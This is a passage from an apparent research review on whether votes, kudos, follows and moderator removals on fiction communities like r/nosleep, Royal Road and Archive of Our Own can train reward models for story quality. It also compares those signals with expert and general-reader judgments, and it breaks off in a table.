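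r/nosleep is a Reddit community for horror. Its main rule is also the title of CrimeReads' *Everything is true here, even if it’s not*, which puts its membership at over 17 million. Authors write in the first person, and readers comment as if the events had really happened. According to The Daily Dot, the rule began as a simple way to stop users from debunking each other's stories and grew into a broader set of rules about realism. This affects how authors can build a plot. A narrator who dies on the last page is awkward, for example, because somebody has to have posted the story.

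A model trained on r/nosleep votes can't learn that readers there want first-person stories, because every story that stays up is in the first person. The votes only compare stories that follow the subreddit's rules, so the model is extrapolating when it scores a third-person story.

Each r/nosleep story is a separate post rather than a reply to a shared prompt, so researchers can't pair stories within a prompt to cancel out differences in audience, as they do with r/WritingPrompts. Readers can vote from the list of posts after seeing only a title, which probably makes titles more important. The random-vote experiment on Reddit posts is therefore a closer match for r/nosleep than the one on comments.

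In *Decomposing the Fundamentals of Creepy Stories*, Goel, Dharmala and colleagues (2022) studied what authors write in r/nosleep and two similar communities. Haunted-house vocabulary became less common over the years, while stories about bodies and school became more common. Stories about disease rose slightly in 2014, when Ebola was in the news, and sharply in 2020. A reward model trained on old votes may therefore have learned from themes that authors now write about less.

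Goel and colleagues also compared the wording of scary stories with that of five other Reddit communities. "Skinwalkers" was 130 times as common in the scary stories. But the comparison communities mostly share confessions and personal anecdotes, so some of the words that were more common in the scary stories may be typical of fiction in general rather than of horror. Within r/nosleep, words typical of scary stories tended to cluster in the middle of a story, while sentences expressing fear followed many patterns. The study didn't look at votes, so its results don't show which stories readers liked.

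### Serials on r/HFY and Royal Road

r/HFY, short for "Humanity, Fuck Yeah", is a Reddit community for science fiction in which humans impress, often by surprising aliens who underestimated them. A story in which humanity turns out to be unremarkable goes against the premise, however well the author writes it. No published study seems to have analysed r/HFY's votes, so the effect of this convention on scores is unknown.

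Many r/HFY stories are serials whose chapters are posted and scored separately, which makes the chapters hard to compare. Suppose 1,000 people read the first chapter and 10% upvote it, for 100 votes. By chapter 30 only 300 readers are left, but they enjoyed the first 29 chapters and 60% of them upvote, for 180 votes. A model trained on those scores would learn to prefer chapter 30, even though it makes little sense on its own.

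Royal Road specialises in long serials, especially progression fantasy, in which the hero steadily grows more powerful. Readers can follow a serial and rate it out of five stars. The site's Rising Stars list promotes newer serials that are gaining readers quickly, so early growth brings more exposure. Authors plan for this, which is partly why newcomers are advised to have 20,000 words, and ideally 50,000, ready before publishing anything.

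In *Rant*, a thread on the Scribble Hub forum, a user complains that once a serial stops growing, Royal Road stops showing it to new readers, even if it has a rating above 4.5 and a few thousand followers. This is only one user's account of the algorithm, but if it is right, a steady release schedule could earn a serial more followers than better prose would.

### What a follow measures

A follow means a reader wants to know when the next chapter appears. Readers may follow because of the premise, the first chapter or the fiftieth, and those who lose interest may never unfollow.

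Spangher and colleagues tested how well the opening chapters of 3,604 Royal Road serials predict follower counts. They compared each serial with others of the same genre and year, so that serials that were older or in popular genres had no automatic advantage. The text-trained model reached an AUC of 0.699 and the criteria-based model 0.632.

The researchers warn against treating the difference as evidence of taste that the criteria miss. They routinely check the language model that scores texts on the criteria by slipping in texts for which they already know the right answer. The model did poorly on this check for Royal Road, so bad scoring, rather than bad criteria, may explain why the criteria predicted followers no better than a simple model based on word sequences.

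Follower counts in the data behind this task are also very low, with an average of 21.4 and a median of 2. For many serials, the task is therefore closer to predicting whether anyone followed at all than to predicting a hit. A model that does well on it may not be useful for ranking serials that already have thousands of followers.

### What a publishing deal measures

Some successful authors take their work off Royal Road to sell it elsewhere. The site labels such a serial a "stub", meaning that the author has removed parts of it, probably because of an exclusive contract such as Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service. Spangher and colleagues treated this label as a sign of a deal. They took 637 stubs and 637 other serials, balanced by topic and period, and had their models predict from an early chapter which were stubs.

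The text-trained model scored 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. But the test had only 142 serials, and the margin of error runs from 0.39 to 0.58, so the model could have missed a weak signal. The criteria-based model, tested on all 1,274 serials, scored 0.566, with a margin of error that excludes guessing. An early chapter probably contains only a little information about later deals.

Before the researchers balanced the time periods, stubs had more action verbs and more dialogue tags such as "she said", and a model using only such features of narrative style scored 0.573. After balancing, it scored 0.521, so much of the apparent difference in style may have come from when the stories were written.

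It isn't surprising that a deal is so hard to predict from the text. Spangher and colleagues point to other factors, such as the author's agent, the publisher's other books and marketing. Authors can also put self-published books into Kindle Unlimited, so a stub doesn't necessarily mean that a publisher chose the work. Some of the other serials may have had deals that the site didn't mark, or may get them later.

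r/nosleep also leads to deals. CrimeReads' list of favourite stories is by an author whose own r/nosleep series was optioned for a film in 2021 and became a debut novel. But treating deals as proof of quality would mean treating an author's business decisions as literary judgments.

### What moderators remove

Moderators' removals show a community's rules in a way that votes can't, because the removed posts include ones that broke those rules. Spangher and colleagues collected 64,788 posts, half of them removed by moderators, from four Reddit communities. Of these posts, 28,342 came from r/nosleep, the only one of the four that publishes fiction. The others are r/books, r/gameofthrones and r/asoiaf, which discusses the novels behind *Game of Thrones*.

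In the first version of this dataset, the removed posts covered eleven months, but the surviving posts from most communities covered less than a week, so a model could tell the groups apart by spotting references to that week's news. After the researchers collected surviving posts again from all eleven months, the text-trained model's AUC fell by two or three points to 0.88.

The criteria-based model reached only 0.606 on the same posts. But when the researchers fitted a separate model for each community, using the same criteria and the same scores, the results were much better:

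| Community | AUC of the criteria-based model |
|---|---|
| All four together | 0.606 |
| r/books | 0.837 |
| r/asoiaf | 0.756 |
| r/nosleep | 0.749 |
| r/gameofthrones | 0.696 |

The pooled model has to give each criterion one weight for all four communities. r/nosleep rewards personal stories in the first person, but they may be off topic on r/books. If a criterion helps a post in one community and hurts it in another, the best single weight is close to zero, and the model loses useful information about both. The text-trained model avoids this problem because it can usually identify a post's community from its text.

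Much of the gap between the two pooled models therefore reflects disagreement between communities, not taste that nobody can put into words. We can't tell how much of the gap remains for r/nosleep, because the 0.88 result pools all four communities. Surface patterns also account for a good deal of the text-trained model's success, since a simple model using only short character sequences reached 0.808 on the pooled posts.

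Volunteer moderators remove posts that they think break a rule, so a removed story isn't necessarily badly written, and many dull stories break no rules. On r/Jokes, stated criteria predicted removals almost as well as the text-trained model did (0.904 compared with 0.922), which is consistent with moderators mostly applying written rules. Developers could use a model trained on removals to check whether a story suits a community before another model ranks it. If they used removed stories as the "rejected" half of preference pairs, they would train the reward model to treat rule-breaking as bad writing.

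Removed stories are also hard to obtain. The researchers found records of 333,834 removed comments on r/WritingPrompts but recovered the original text of only 414.

### Can language models recognise local taste?

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what a particular community will approve of. It used 75,000 Reddit comments from 2016 and 2017, collected from 15 communities, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. None of the communities publishes fiction.

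Half of the comments scored in the top 5% for their community, and the other half in the bottom 70%. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier. The researchers trained some models on comments from all the communities together and others on one community at a time. They also had general-purpose language models judge the comments using a description of the community, without any training on the votes.

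| Model | How it learned about the community | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text-reading model | Trained on one community at a time | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT | Trained on all 15 together | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression on features of the text | Trained on one community at a time | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on features of the text | Trained on all 15 together | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Trained on votes, and shown the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.71 |
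| GPT-4o | Untrained, and shown the same context | 0.62 |

Training on votes helped much more than providing a written description of the community. Without special prompting, the general-purpose models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had approved of. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or casually profane comments as low effort, and dismissed in-jokes as irrelevant.

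The wording of the question may explain part of that 80%. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% for its community, and a model that took this literally would say yes about one time in twenty, although half of the test comments were in the top 5%. The general-purpose models also answered only yes or no, which limits their AUC. With such answers, AUC is the average of the share of approved comments that the model accepts and the share of other comments that it rejects. A model that accepts 20% of the approved comments and rejects 96% of the others gets 0.58. The comparison with Gemma is fairer, because Gemma also gave one-word answers. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

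The study also found that some communities reward opposite things. Talking about oneself made approval more likely in the advice communities and less likely in the science ones. Polite, supportive language was the strongest predictor of approval in advice communities but counted slightly against a comment in gaming communities.

### Training on one community or several

Preference pairs from communities with opposite tastes partly cancel out. Suppose readers in one community prefer a first-person version of a story 70% of the time, and readers in another prefer it 30%. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on the first community would score the first-person version $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. If each community supplies half of the pairs, the first-person version wins 50% of them, and a model trained on all the pairs would score the two versions equally.

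If the first community supplies three quarters of the pairs, the first-person version wins $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of them, and the score difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The model then favors the first-person version less strongly than the larger community does, while the smaller community prefers the other version.

This calculation assumes that the model can't identify which community a pair comes from. A capable model often can, which may be why pooling lowered AUC by only 0.01 for ModernBERT but by 0.04 for logistic regression. The pooled ModernBERT did no better than the separate models, even though it had about fifteen times as much training data as each of them. For fiction, the risk is greatest when a developer uses a pooled reward model on new stories that don't clearly belong to any of the communities, because the model then has no good basis for applying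 one community's taste over another's.

Training on one community avoids the conflict but produces a model of that community's taste. A reward model trained on r/HFY votes might give a high score to a story about human ingenuity and a low one to an equally good story about human failure. That is useful for someone writing for r/HFY, but a problem if the developer presents the score as a measure of story quality. Splitting the data further doesn't necessarily help. Training a separate model for each genre within r/WritingPrompts brought no gain, perhaps because readers of different genres there want similar things, or because each model had too little data.

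No published study appears to have trained a reward model on one story community's votes and tested it on another's. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues compared their StoryER model's scores with people's ratings of 200 scary stories. The correlation was 0.58, the same as for 200 r/WritingPrompts stories. This is encouraging, but ratings collected for a study aren't votes from a horror community with its own conventions. Some of the agreement may also come from basic fluency, since perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings of the scary stories, compared with 0.18 for the r/WritingPrompts ones.

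Researchers could directly test how much the communities' tastes differ by training a separate model on each community's votes and having every model predict the votes in all of them. If a model trained on r/nosleep predicted r/HFY's votes nearly as well as r/HFY's own model did, the two communities would probably have similar tastes. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to match stories by length and posting date, and use only opening chapters so that a serial's existing fans didn't skew the result.

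## Kudos, hits and bookmarks as signals of fan-fiction quality

Archive of Our Own (AO3) shows each work's kudos next to its hits, the number of times people have opened it. Hits give a rough idea of audience size, which Reddit's data lacks. Dividing kudos by hits is an imperfect correction for exposure, because a reader who returns to a work can add more hits but not more kudos. Several studies of fan fiction nonetheless treat this ratio as a measure of how much readers liked a work.

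AO3 is large enough to supply many preference pairs. It had passed 300,000 works and 40,000 registered users by 2012 (AO3, 2012), and by 2026 it had 17 million works and 10 million registered users (AO3, 2026).

### What each count records

Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, dates the kudos button to December 2010. Each registered user can leave one kudos per work. In March 2020, AO3 (2020) moved its roughly 640 million kudos to a database table that rejects duplicates, which lowered the counts of some works. Authors can't leave kudos on their own works. AO3 (2010) added this rule within a week of introducing the button because some authors had done so by accident. Readers without an account can also leave kudos. *An initial look at kudos on AO3 D:BH fics*, an analysis of 3.1 million kudos, took the names of registered users and the number of guests from the kudos list under each story.

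AO3 has no downvote, so without the hit count, nobody could tell a work that bored 500 readers from one that nobody opened. Kudos also don't come in degrees, and readers can leave them at any point. The count stays the same whether a reader who left kudos after chapter 1 goes on to love or hate chapter 20, because they can't add another.

The other counts are harder to interpret. *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers may bookmark a work before reading it, to save it for later. Comments take more effort than kudos, but one enthusiastic reader can comment on every chapter, and AO3 lets authors restrict comments to registered users.

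Subscribers get an email when something new appears. In 2012 the archive had more than 71,000 subscriptions to authors but only about 10,000 to individual works. A new story by an author with many subscribers therefore has an audience before anyone has read it.

Hits have the most complicated rule. Since April 2020, a visit to a work has added a hit unless the visitor is one of its creators or the same IP address has visited the work in the last 24 hours (AO3, 2020). An IP address identifies an internet connection, so two people who share one may count as a single visitor. A reader who opens fifty chapters of a work in a day adds one hit, the same as a reader who closes the first chapter after a sentence.

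### Why kudos divided by hits misleads

If $K$ is the number of kudos, $H$ the number of hits and $R$ the number of different readers, then

$$\frac{K}{H} = \frac{K/R}{H/R}$$

The numerator on the right-hand side is the share of readers who left kudos, which is what researchers want to know. The denominator is the average number of visits per reader. AO3 doesn't publish the number of different readers, $R$, and it deletes the IP addresses behind the hits within 48 hours, so nobody can use them to work out $R$ later.

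Suppose 1,000 people read a one-chapter story and 100 of them leave kudos. The ratio of kudos to hits is 0.10. If the author then publishes a story in ten weekly chapters and the same 1,000 people come back for each, they still leave only 100 kudos but add 10,000 hits, and the ratio falls to 0.01.

| What the 1,000 readers do | Hits | Kudos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a one-chapter story | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
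| Read ten chapters in one sitting | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Read ten chapters on ten different days | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Read on different days, with half of those remaining giving up after each chapter | about 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

The last row shows the most serious problem with using the ratio as a quality score. A serial that loses half its readers after every chapter has five times the ratio of one that keeps them all. Its readers would probably leave fewer kudos, but the number would have to fall from 100 to 20 for the two ratios to match.

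Rereading also adds hits without adding kudos. Fanlore quotes a reader who had opened one favourite story 176 times and could leave only one kudos. Some visits have nothing to do with the story. In Fanlore's *Archive of Our Own & Hits*, a writer reports that hits on their story "Open Enrollment" climb every year when Americans sign up for health insurance. Web crawlers add hits too, and readers who download a work can reread it without adding any.

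The rule for counting hits also changed in April 2020. Before then, a visit to a serial counted only if the reader opened the first chapter or the whole work on one page, so subscribers who followed an email link straight to a new chapter added no hits. If all the readers in the example had done that after chapter 1, the ten-chapter serial would have kept its ratio of 0.10. Under the current rule, its ratio would be 0.01.

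The old rule also ignored a visit if the previous visitor had the same IP address. A fan who returned every day to a story nobody else visited added one hit in total, while a fan of a busy story added one on nearly every visit, because other people had visited in between. For several weeks before the change, AO3 couldn't add any hits from logged-out visitors, though people went on leaving kudos. AO3 reports that kudos in April 2020 were 23% above their February level. Works that readers discovered in those weeks may therefore have kudos-to-hits ratios that are too high.

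### Age ratings and the style that goes with them

Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *I only read it for the plot!*, found a similar problem with age ratings. They collected about 250,000 works based on *Harry Potter*, *Percy Jackson* and *The Lord of the Rings*, leaving out works without a rating. About a fifth were rated Explicit. Explicit works were more common than other works among those with very high hits and kudos, but they generally had fewer kudos per hit.

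Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute this to rereading. That is plausible, but they had no count of returning readers to check it against. Embarrassment may contribute, since a registered user's name appears in the kudos list. (A reader can avoid this by logging out first.)

They also found that, controlling for fandom, length, publication date and author, Explicit works were less conversational than works for general audiences and had more features typical of narrative, such as past tenses and third-person pronouns. A reward model given only the text could therefore recognise Explicit works by their style. If it were trained on kudos divided by hits, it would learn to score that style lower, even though these works may have low ratios because readers like them enough to return to them.

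A 2024 study by Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan, described in *Beyond Style*, their review of computational research on fan fiction, used the ratio to measure appreciation and found that fans preferred less narrative and a more conversational style. The study did not account for age ratings. Explicit works have more narrative, a less conversational style and a low ratio, so some of the apparent preference for conversation may be an effect of the rating.

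### How readers find a work

Even a perfect count of readers wouldn't make all works comparable, because readers choose what to open. According to *13 Fun Facts About AO3*, an anonymous guide, the archive has no recommendation feed. Readers usually start from a fandom, a character or a relationship, narrow the list with tags, and sort it by update date, length, kudos, comments or bookmarks.

The size of the fandom limits how many people might see a work, much as the popularity of a prompt does on Reddit. The pairing (the two characters in the central relationship) also limits the audience, because many fans read only about one couple. Language affects the counts too. Fanlore notes that in January 2021 many of the ten most-opened works were in Mandarin, but not many of the ten with the most kudos were, possibly because readers of the Mandarin works respond on other sites.

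Each new chapter returns a serial to the top of lists sorted by date of update, so a serial posted in ten installments reaches the top ten times, while a story posted all at once does so only once. Like the music experiment that put the most downloaded song at the top, lists sorted by kudos make works with many kudos easier to find, so those works collect more. One reader quoted by Fanlore sorts by kudos and then looks for a kudos-to-hits ratio of at least 5%. Others have used browser extensions that sort works by this ratio, which gives works with a high ratio more exposure too.

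### Familiar stories attract readers, unusual ones please them

Jing and colleagues examined whether fan-fiction readers prefer the familiar or the new. In March 2016 they downloaded 671,908 English-language works from 23 fandoms, and they analysed those of more than 500 words. They compared each work with everything published in its fandom over the previous six months. A topic model turned each text into a mix of 100 topics, and the work's novelty was its distance from the average mix. If $f$ is the work's own mix, $c$ is the fandom's average and $v$ lies halfway between them,

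$$\text{novelty} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(c \,\|\, v) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(f \,\|\, v)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Take an invented fandom with only two topics, whose average work is 80% romance and 20% battles. A story with the same mix has a novelty of 0. One with 20% romance and 80% battles scores about 0.28, on a scale where 1 means that the story shares no topics with the average.

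Kudos, hits, comments and bookmarks all fell as novelty rose, but the ratio of kudos to hits was higher for the most novel quarter of works than for the least novel quarter, both overall and within most fandoms. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers to a work, but that readers who open something more unusual are more likely to enjoy it, up to a point. Their regressions controlled for fandom, number of chapters, date, the author's total output, content warnings and whether the work featured one of the fandom's five most common pairings.

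A reward model trained on kudos from this archive could therefore learn to score familiar stories higher, while one trained on kudos divided by hits might score unusual ones higher. Neither label is clearly right, because raw kudos favour works that appear in popular searches, and the ratio may penalise familiar stories if people reread them for comfort. The researchers also found the higher ratio for novel stories only when they measured novelty by comparing topics, not individual words.

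Average effects also hide extreme exceptions. "I am Groot", a work in the top 0.1% for novelty, repeats that sentence 437 times to tell a story from the point of view of a Marvel character who can say nothing else. Fanlore lists a work of the same name, almost certainly the same one, as having the most kudos in the whole archive in August 2014, with 12,867 less than four weeks after its author posted it. In a dataset of pairs based on raw kudos, it would have beaten every other work in its fandom. Readers were rewarding a good joke for people who knew the film, but a reward model given only the text could not distinguish this from a liking for repetition.

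### Reading difficulty and an arithmetic trap

*Patterns of Quality* (Jacobsen, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,986 AO3 works from the same three fandoms with 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. It measured each text's reading difficulty, which rises with sentence length and the share of uncommon words, and its number of nouns and adjectives per verb. It also measured the persistence of emotional tone, which is higher when a story's mood keeps moving in one direction for longer.

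They then checked how each feature correlated with popularity and with appreciation. For fan fiction, they measured popularity by hits and appreciation by the ratio of kudos to hits. For novels, they used the number of Goodreads ratings and the average rating.

| Text feature | Fan fiction: hits | Fan fiction: kudos divided by hits | Novels: number of ratings | Novels: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
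| Reading difficulty | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Nouns and adjectives per verb | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Persistence of emotional tone | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Novels that were easier to read got more ratings and higher ones, while easier fan fiction got more hits but a lower ratio. Jacobsen and colleagues offer two explanations: fans may want something different from what Goodreads users want, or the ratio may be closer to expert judgment, since canonical books also tend to have more demanding prose.

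A simpler possible explanation is that hits are the denominator of the kudos-to-hits ratio, so a feature that brings extra visits without extra kudos will correlate positively with hits and negatively with the ratio. The correlations for all three features change sign between the two fan-fiction columns. None changes sign for the novels, where the average rating isn't calculated from the number of ratings. The correlations don't control for length or number of chapters, and the works average about 11,000 words, so many probably appeared in instalments. If serials tend to be easier to read, repeat visits alone could produce part of the pattern.

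The correlations are also weak. A correlation of 0.18 means that reading difficulty accounts for about 3% of the variation in how works rank on the ratio. And difficulty isn't always a sign of sophistication. The researchers found very long run-on sentences in the fan fiction with the highest difficulty scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues called the works with the highest ratios "canonical" for comparison with classic novels. Half of the works had a ratio above 5.49%, and a quarter were above 8.29%. In the invented example, the one-chapter story, at 10%, would be in the top quarter, while the ten-chapter serial with the same readers and kudos, at 1%, would be far below the median.

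### Predicting success from tags and networks

*Beyond Style* describes three projects in which other researchers sorted fan fiction into successes and failures and trained models to tell them apart. Mattei and colleagues (2020) counted a *Harry Potter* story as a success if it had more reviews than the average for *Harry Potter* stories of similar length, and as a failure if it had none. Leonardi and colleagues (2024), also using *Harry Potter* stories, required more than six reviews for a success and fewer than two for a failure. A third project, from 2024, used stories about the television series *Supernatural* and set the threshold at ten likes, which split the stories evenly.

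All three found that successful stories were longer, but they agreed less about style. Mattei and colleagues found simpler sentences and more signs of dialogue in the successful stories, while Leonardi and colleagues found longer words and more nouns. The *Supernatural* project found a wider vocabulary and more romance, though the wider vocabulary may partly reflect length, since longer stories usually contain more different words. *Beyond Style* also points out that none of the three accounted for a story's age, although older stories have had more time to collect reviews and likes.

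The *Supernatural* project's models used the story writers' tags as well as features of the text. This is reasonable for predicting popularity, but it makes the results less useful for training a reward model. A "romance" tag describes a story's subject and also helps romance readers find it. A model that uses the tag to predict likes may succeed because of how many people search for romance, rather than because of anything in the writing. Review counts would be even worse inputs, because reviews and likes both depend on how many people read the story.

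*Analyzing Network Effects on a Fanfiction Community* (Carvallo and Parra, 2019) uses logistic regression to predict which authors have a following, without using the text of their stories. It samples about 83,600 user profiles from FanFiction.net, another large archive, and builds a network in which a link means that one user has named another as a favourite author. Among the 8,877 authors in the regression, those who had written more stories were more likely to have a following. Adding each author's position in the network raised the model's pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, where 1 would be perfect) from 0.12 to 0.34.

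Much of this improvement may be circular, because the same favourite links determine both an author's position in the network and the following that the model predicts. The network was also small, with 1,734 users and 2,766 links. Because the outcome was an author's following, the study can't show how much a following adds to the votes on a particular story.

Kudos can be a misleading signal of quality if authors differ greatly in how many followers they have, because two equally good stories can start with very different audiences. AO3 normally shows who wrote each story, unlike the Reddit data in CreativePreferences, so researchers could account for differences between authors.

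### Building fairer pairs from the archive

*Beyond Style* doesn't mention any reward model trained on kudos. Most of the projects it covers study either the style of popular stories or how stories portray gender, and it doesn't describe any that produced "chosen" and "rejected" pairs for training a writing model. The findings above suggest how someone could build them.

The safest starting point is complete, one-chapter works in a single language. Updates can't return them to the top of a list, and readers don't come back for later chapters, which removes the largest known distortion in the ratio. Both works in a pair should have the same fandom, central pairing and age rating, and similar lengths, perhaps within 20% of each other. Across the dataset, the longer work should win about half of the pairs.

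Both authors should also have posted in the same period, preferably after the counting rule changed in April 2020. Authors can import old works from other sites, and Jing and colleagues dropped everything dated before 2010 because those dates may not show when a work reached the archive. Even within a matched period, researchers should check whether the earlier work wins more often, and balance the pairs if it does.

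These rules sharply reduce the number of works that can be compared. The 2025 comparison of age ratings contained 1,488 Explicit works based on *The Lord of the Rings*. Sorting them into ten pairings, five length bands and ten years would create 500 groups with an average of three works each. Matching by month instead of year would create 6,000 groups, most of them empty. The 48,799 Explicit *Harry Potter* works would average about 98 per yearly group and eight per monthly group. A group of 98 works can form 4,753 pairs, so without a limit on pairs per group, the largest fandoms would supply nearly all the training data.

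Raw kudos favour works with more exposure, and the ratio of kudos to hits penalises rereading, so one cautious way to label the pairs would be to keep only those in which the same story leads on both measures. Suppose story A has 300 kudos and 6,000 hits, and story B has 200 kudos and 2,500 hits. A has more kudos, but B has the higher ratio (0.08 compared with 0.05), so the rule would discard the pair. This may well discard a pair that raw kudos would have labelled correctly. If A's readers visited three times each on average, it had 2,000 readers and 15% of them left kudos, compared with 8% for B if nobody opened B twice. But nobody can see those return visits, and an archive of 17 million works is large enough that losing some good pairs matters little.

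The size of an author's following needs a separate correction. Researchers could pair two works by the same author, which removes most of the difference in reputation, although the later work may benefit from subscribers the earlier one attracted. They could also pair works by authors whose previous works received similar numbers of kudos. This would keep more data but remove some of the advantage good writers have earned, because skill is one reason for their earlier kudos.

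Several distortions would remain. A recommendation on another site can send hundreds of readers to only one of two matched works. *How can you tell if a fanwork is popular on AO3?* (2016), a post by a fan who studies the archive's statistics, lists recommendations as one reason hits can rise without a similar rise in kudos. Readers can sort by kudos, so an early lead can still grow. Fake kudos from automated accounts may affect some works. Even after solving all of these problems, a researcher would still need to settle whether using the archive's stories for training is acceptable at all.

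Matching also can't correct for how readers choose stories. They see the title, summary and tags first, and those who dislike the premise mostly stay away. The kudos come from people who already wanted that kind of story about those characters and who know the original well enough to fill in what the author leaves out. A story that never describes its two leads can work well for them. A reward model trained on their kudos may then give a high score to original fiction that describes its characters just as little, even though readers of that fiction don't already know the characters.

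## How far votes and vote-trained models agree with expert readers

No published study seems to have compared a reward model trained on story votes with the judgments of professional writers or editors. A limited search of the papers that cite LitBench (Fein et al.) found none. LitBench checked its own model's choices with crowd-workers.

Later papers mostly use LitBench to test new judges against the same votes. *UniCreative* (2026), for example, describes a model that critiques two texts before choosing between them. The model matched LitBench's labels 80.7% of the time, compared with 78% for the best models in the LitBench paper, so it predicts Reddit votes better. Li and colleagues also tested their EnGRICH models on 1,959 pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark, but those pairs come from LMArena, where the public votes between two chatbots' answers. *Beyond Correctness* has labels from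 trained annotators and criticises LitBench for confusing preference with popularity and timing, but none of the 21 models it tests was trained on LitBench.

LitBench's 78% can't tell us the answer indirectly either. Let $m$ be the share of pairs on which a model agrees with the votes, and $v$ the share on which the votes agree with experts. Each pair has only two possible winners, so the model also agrees with the experts whenever both of them disagree with the votes. The share $a$ on which the model agrees with the experts can lie anywhere in the range

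$$|m + v - 1| \le a \le 1 - |m - v|$$

Suppose the votes agree with experts on 60% of pairs. A model that matches 78% of the votes could then agree with the experts on anywhere from 38% to 82% of pairs. If the pairs where the model differs from the votes were unrelated to the pairs where the experts do, the model would agree with the experts on about 56%. Agreement could be higher because some votes differ from expert opinion only by chance, and a model can't learn those chance differences from the text. It could be lower if the model has learned the tastes that voters have and experts don't.

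### The same passages, judged by experts and general readers

The best evidence on how trained and untrained readers differ comes from an experiment with imitations of famous authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) both report on it, with different numbers of general readers.

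The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing from a leading US programme. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The instructions for each passage contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages.

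GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on that author's complete works.

Readers then compared a human passage with a machine passage on the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. Three experts judged each pair, and none judged their own work. General readers also judged each pair, five from a pool of 131 in the 2026 paper and about 20 from a pool of 516 in the current version of the 2025 paper. All the general readers had been to college and came from the United States or Britain.

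| | Prompted models: experts | Prompted models: general readers | Fine-tuned models: experts | Fine-tuned models: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the majority preferred the human passage | 82.7% | 44.0% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Individual judgments in favour of the human passage | about 73% | about 43% | 42% | 30% |
| Agreement within the group (κ) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

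The majority figures come from the 2026 paper and the rest from the 2025 paper. Taking the majority leaves out the experts who dissented, which is why agreement rises from 73% of individual judgments to 82.7% of pairs.

With the prompted models, the experts' majority preferred the human passage in 38.7 percentage points more of the pairs than the general readers' majority did, so the two majorities can have agreed on at most 61% of the pairs. The same limit applies to how often a reward model that predicted the general readers' majority perfectly would match the experts' majority on these passages.

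After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine passages overall, but the totals don't show how often they chose the same passage in a pair. They could have agreed on as few as 31% of the pairs or as many as 93%.

The last row of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often readers agree than chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

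With the prompted models, two experts would agree on about 61% of pairs by chance, because both usually preferred the human passage. Their κ of 0.41 means they actually agreed on about 77%. Two general readers agreed on about 55%, compared with 51% expected by chance.

Some of the difference between the experts and the general readers may reflect effort rather than training. The experts earned $75 for judging ten pairs, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The experts had also written passages following the same kind of instructions, so they had already thought hard about the task.

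The experiment's implications for story votes are less clear, because every pair compared a human-written passage with a machine-written one. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, but general readers were not. Cliché density explained about 16% of this effect. Pangram flagged only 3% of the machine passages produced after fine-tuning, and the overall preferences of experts and general readers were much closer for these passages.

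Much of the disagreement was probably about the mannerisms of 2024 chatbots, which don't appear in Reddit stories written before chatbots existed. But amateur writers use clichés too, and if general readers mind them less than experts do, voters and experts would also disagree about human stories. In the fine-tuned comparison, experts still favoured the machine in 58% of their judgments and general readers in 70% of theirs, a difference too large to be chance.

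### What each group looks for

Everyone in the experiment had to explain their choices. General readers often wrote that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences were famously long.

The experts wrote more, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what a passage revealed about a character's motives, and whether an image supported the theme. They disliked repetition and prose that explained what the dialogue had already made clear. Two experts independently rejected the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for that reason.

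The reasons people give for a choice aren't always their real ones, and trained writers have had more practice at producing explanations. In an interview after the experiment, one expert admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Some experts may therefore judge more like general readers than their written reasons suggest.

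*The Reader is the Metric* avoids this problem by inferring what readers value from their choices. It combines five existing datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. It models each reader's preferences using 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and sorts the readers into two groups without using information about their backgrounds.

Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most in the group with most of the general readers. In the group with most of the experts, the important features included topic variety, sentence rhythm and emotional range. These features fit the reasons readers gave in the other experiment fairly well.

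But the general readers and the experts in this study read different texts. Four of the datasets show how closely the two are tied together:

| Readers | What they compared | How often they preferred the machine text |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model | 58% |
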